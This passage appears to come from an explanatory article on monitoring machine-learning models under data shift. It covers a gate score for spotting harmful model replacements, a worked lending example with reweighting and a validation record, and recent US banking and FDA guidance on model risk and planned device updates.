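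One test of the gate score used an image classifier trained on photographs and 20 possible replacements adapted to sketches. A replacement counted as harmful if it raised the loss on photographs by more than 0.13. The gate score separated harmful from harmless replacements perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, while a standard measure based on the model's confidence had an AUC of 0.980. With only 20 replacements, that difference is one or two pairs of harmful and harmless replacements ranked in the wrong order, so the test is only weak evidence that the gate score is better.

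A larger difference between the models' outputs may not mean that retraining did more harm. In another experiment, Anjidani and colleagues compared two ways of choosing paintings to label for retraining. After 250 labels, the first method had produced the larger difference in outputs (66.6, against 44.7), which they interpret as harmful instability. But the loss on the original photographs had changed less with the first method (4.48) than with the second (5.11).

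A lender that has kept its reference data may not need an indirect score. It can compare both models' errors on the old labelled loans, as long as neither model was trained on those loans.

This direct test is misleading after concept shift, which the TRACE guarantee does not cover either. In case C, a replacement model that has correctly learned the new risks of lending to the self-employed may do worse on old loans to them, because those loans reflect the old risks. The lender should instead test both models on recent loans, weighted back to the old mix. The weights would be 80% / 50% = 1.6 for salaried borrowers and 20% / 50% = 0.4 for the self-employed.

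### What to record

A validator, the person who checks a model independently of its developers, should be able to repeat the diagnosis from the written record. For case C, with 8,000 reference loans and 2,000 current ones, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data windows | Loans approved in 2023 and in the first half of 2025, each followed for twelve months |
| Error rate | 14% in the reference data, 24% in the current data |
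| Rise in error | 10 points (95% interval 8.0 to 12.0) |
| Domain AUC | 0.65 (0.64 to 0.66) |
| Effective sample size | 5,120, or 64% of the reference loans |
| Reweighted reference error | 20% (18.7% to 21.3%) |
| Residual | 4 points (1.9 to 6.1) |

These intervals assume that employment type is the only input. The record should also name the model version, the definition of default, the approval rules and the variables used for weighting. If the lender capped weights or excluded applicants, the record should give the cap and the share excluded, since either choice can change the residual.

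The record should then state the chosen repair, the evidence for it and the result that would show it had failed. In case C, the lender might retrain the model for self-employed applicants and expect its error rate for them to fall from 38% to about 30%. If that rate stays at 38% on later loans, the new model has not solved the problem, even if a return to the old mix of applicants has lowered the overall error.

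### Guidance from US regulators

Many descriptions of bank model monitoring, including Wang's April 2026 paper, still refer to SR 11-7, the guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2.

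Under the new guidance, banks should compare predictions with outcomes and monitor whether a model still works as products, clients and market conditions change. If performance differs meaningfully from what a bank expected, it should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The agencies don't prescribe a test for covariate shift or a threshold for the domain AUC, so each bank has to justify its own. They say good documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

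The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which Wang cites for the warning that performance may change because of the lender's strategy rather than the model. The warning is still sound, but a validator can no longer cite the 1997 document as current guidance.

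In November, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework mainly covers generative AI and agents. According to a footnote, the April principles apply to other AI models, which would include the invented lender's model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI models that count as medical devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the agency warns that performance may "change or degrade over time" and advises manufacturers to plan how they will monitor it after release. MedTech Dive reports that the agency's device centre intends to issue a final version.

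The FDA has finalised its guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and the performance the device must maintain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer of an approved device does not need to file a supplement for a change that follows the plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective. A manufacturer that expects to recalibrate its model on recent outcomes could therefore include recalibration in the plan, along with the tests each new version must pass.
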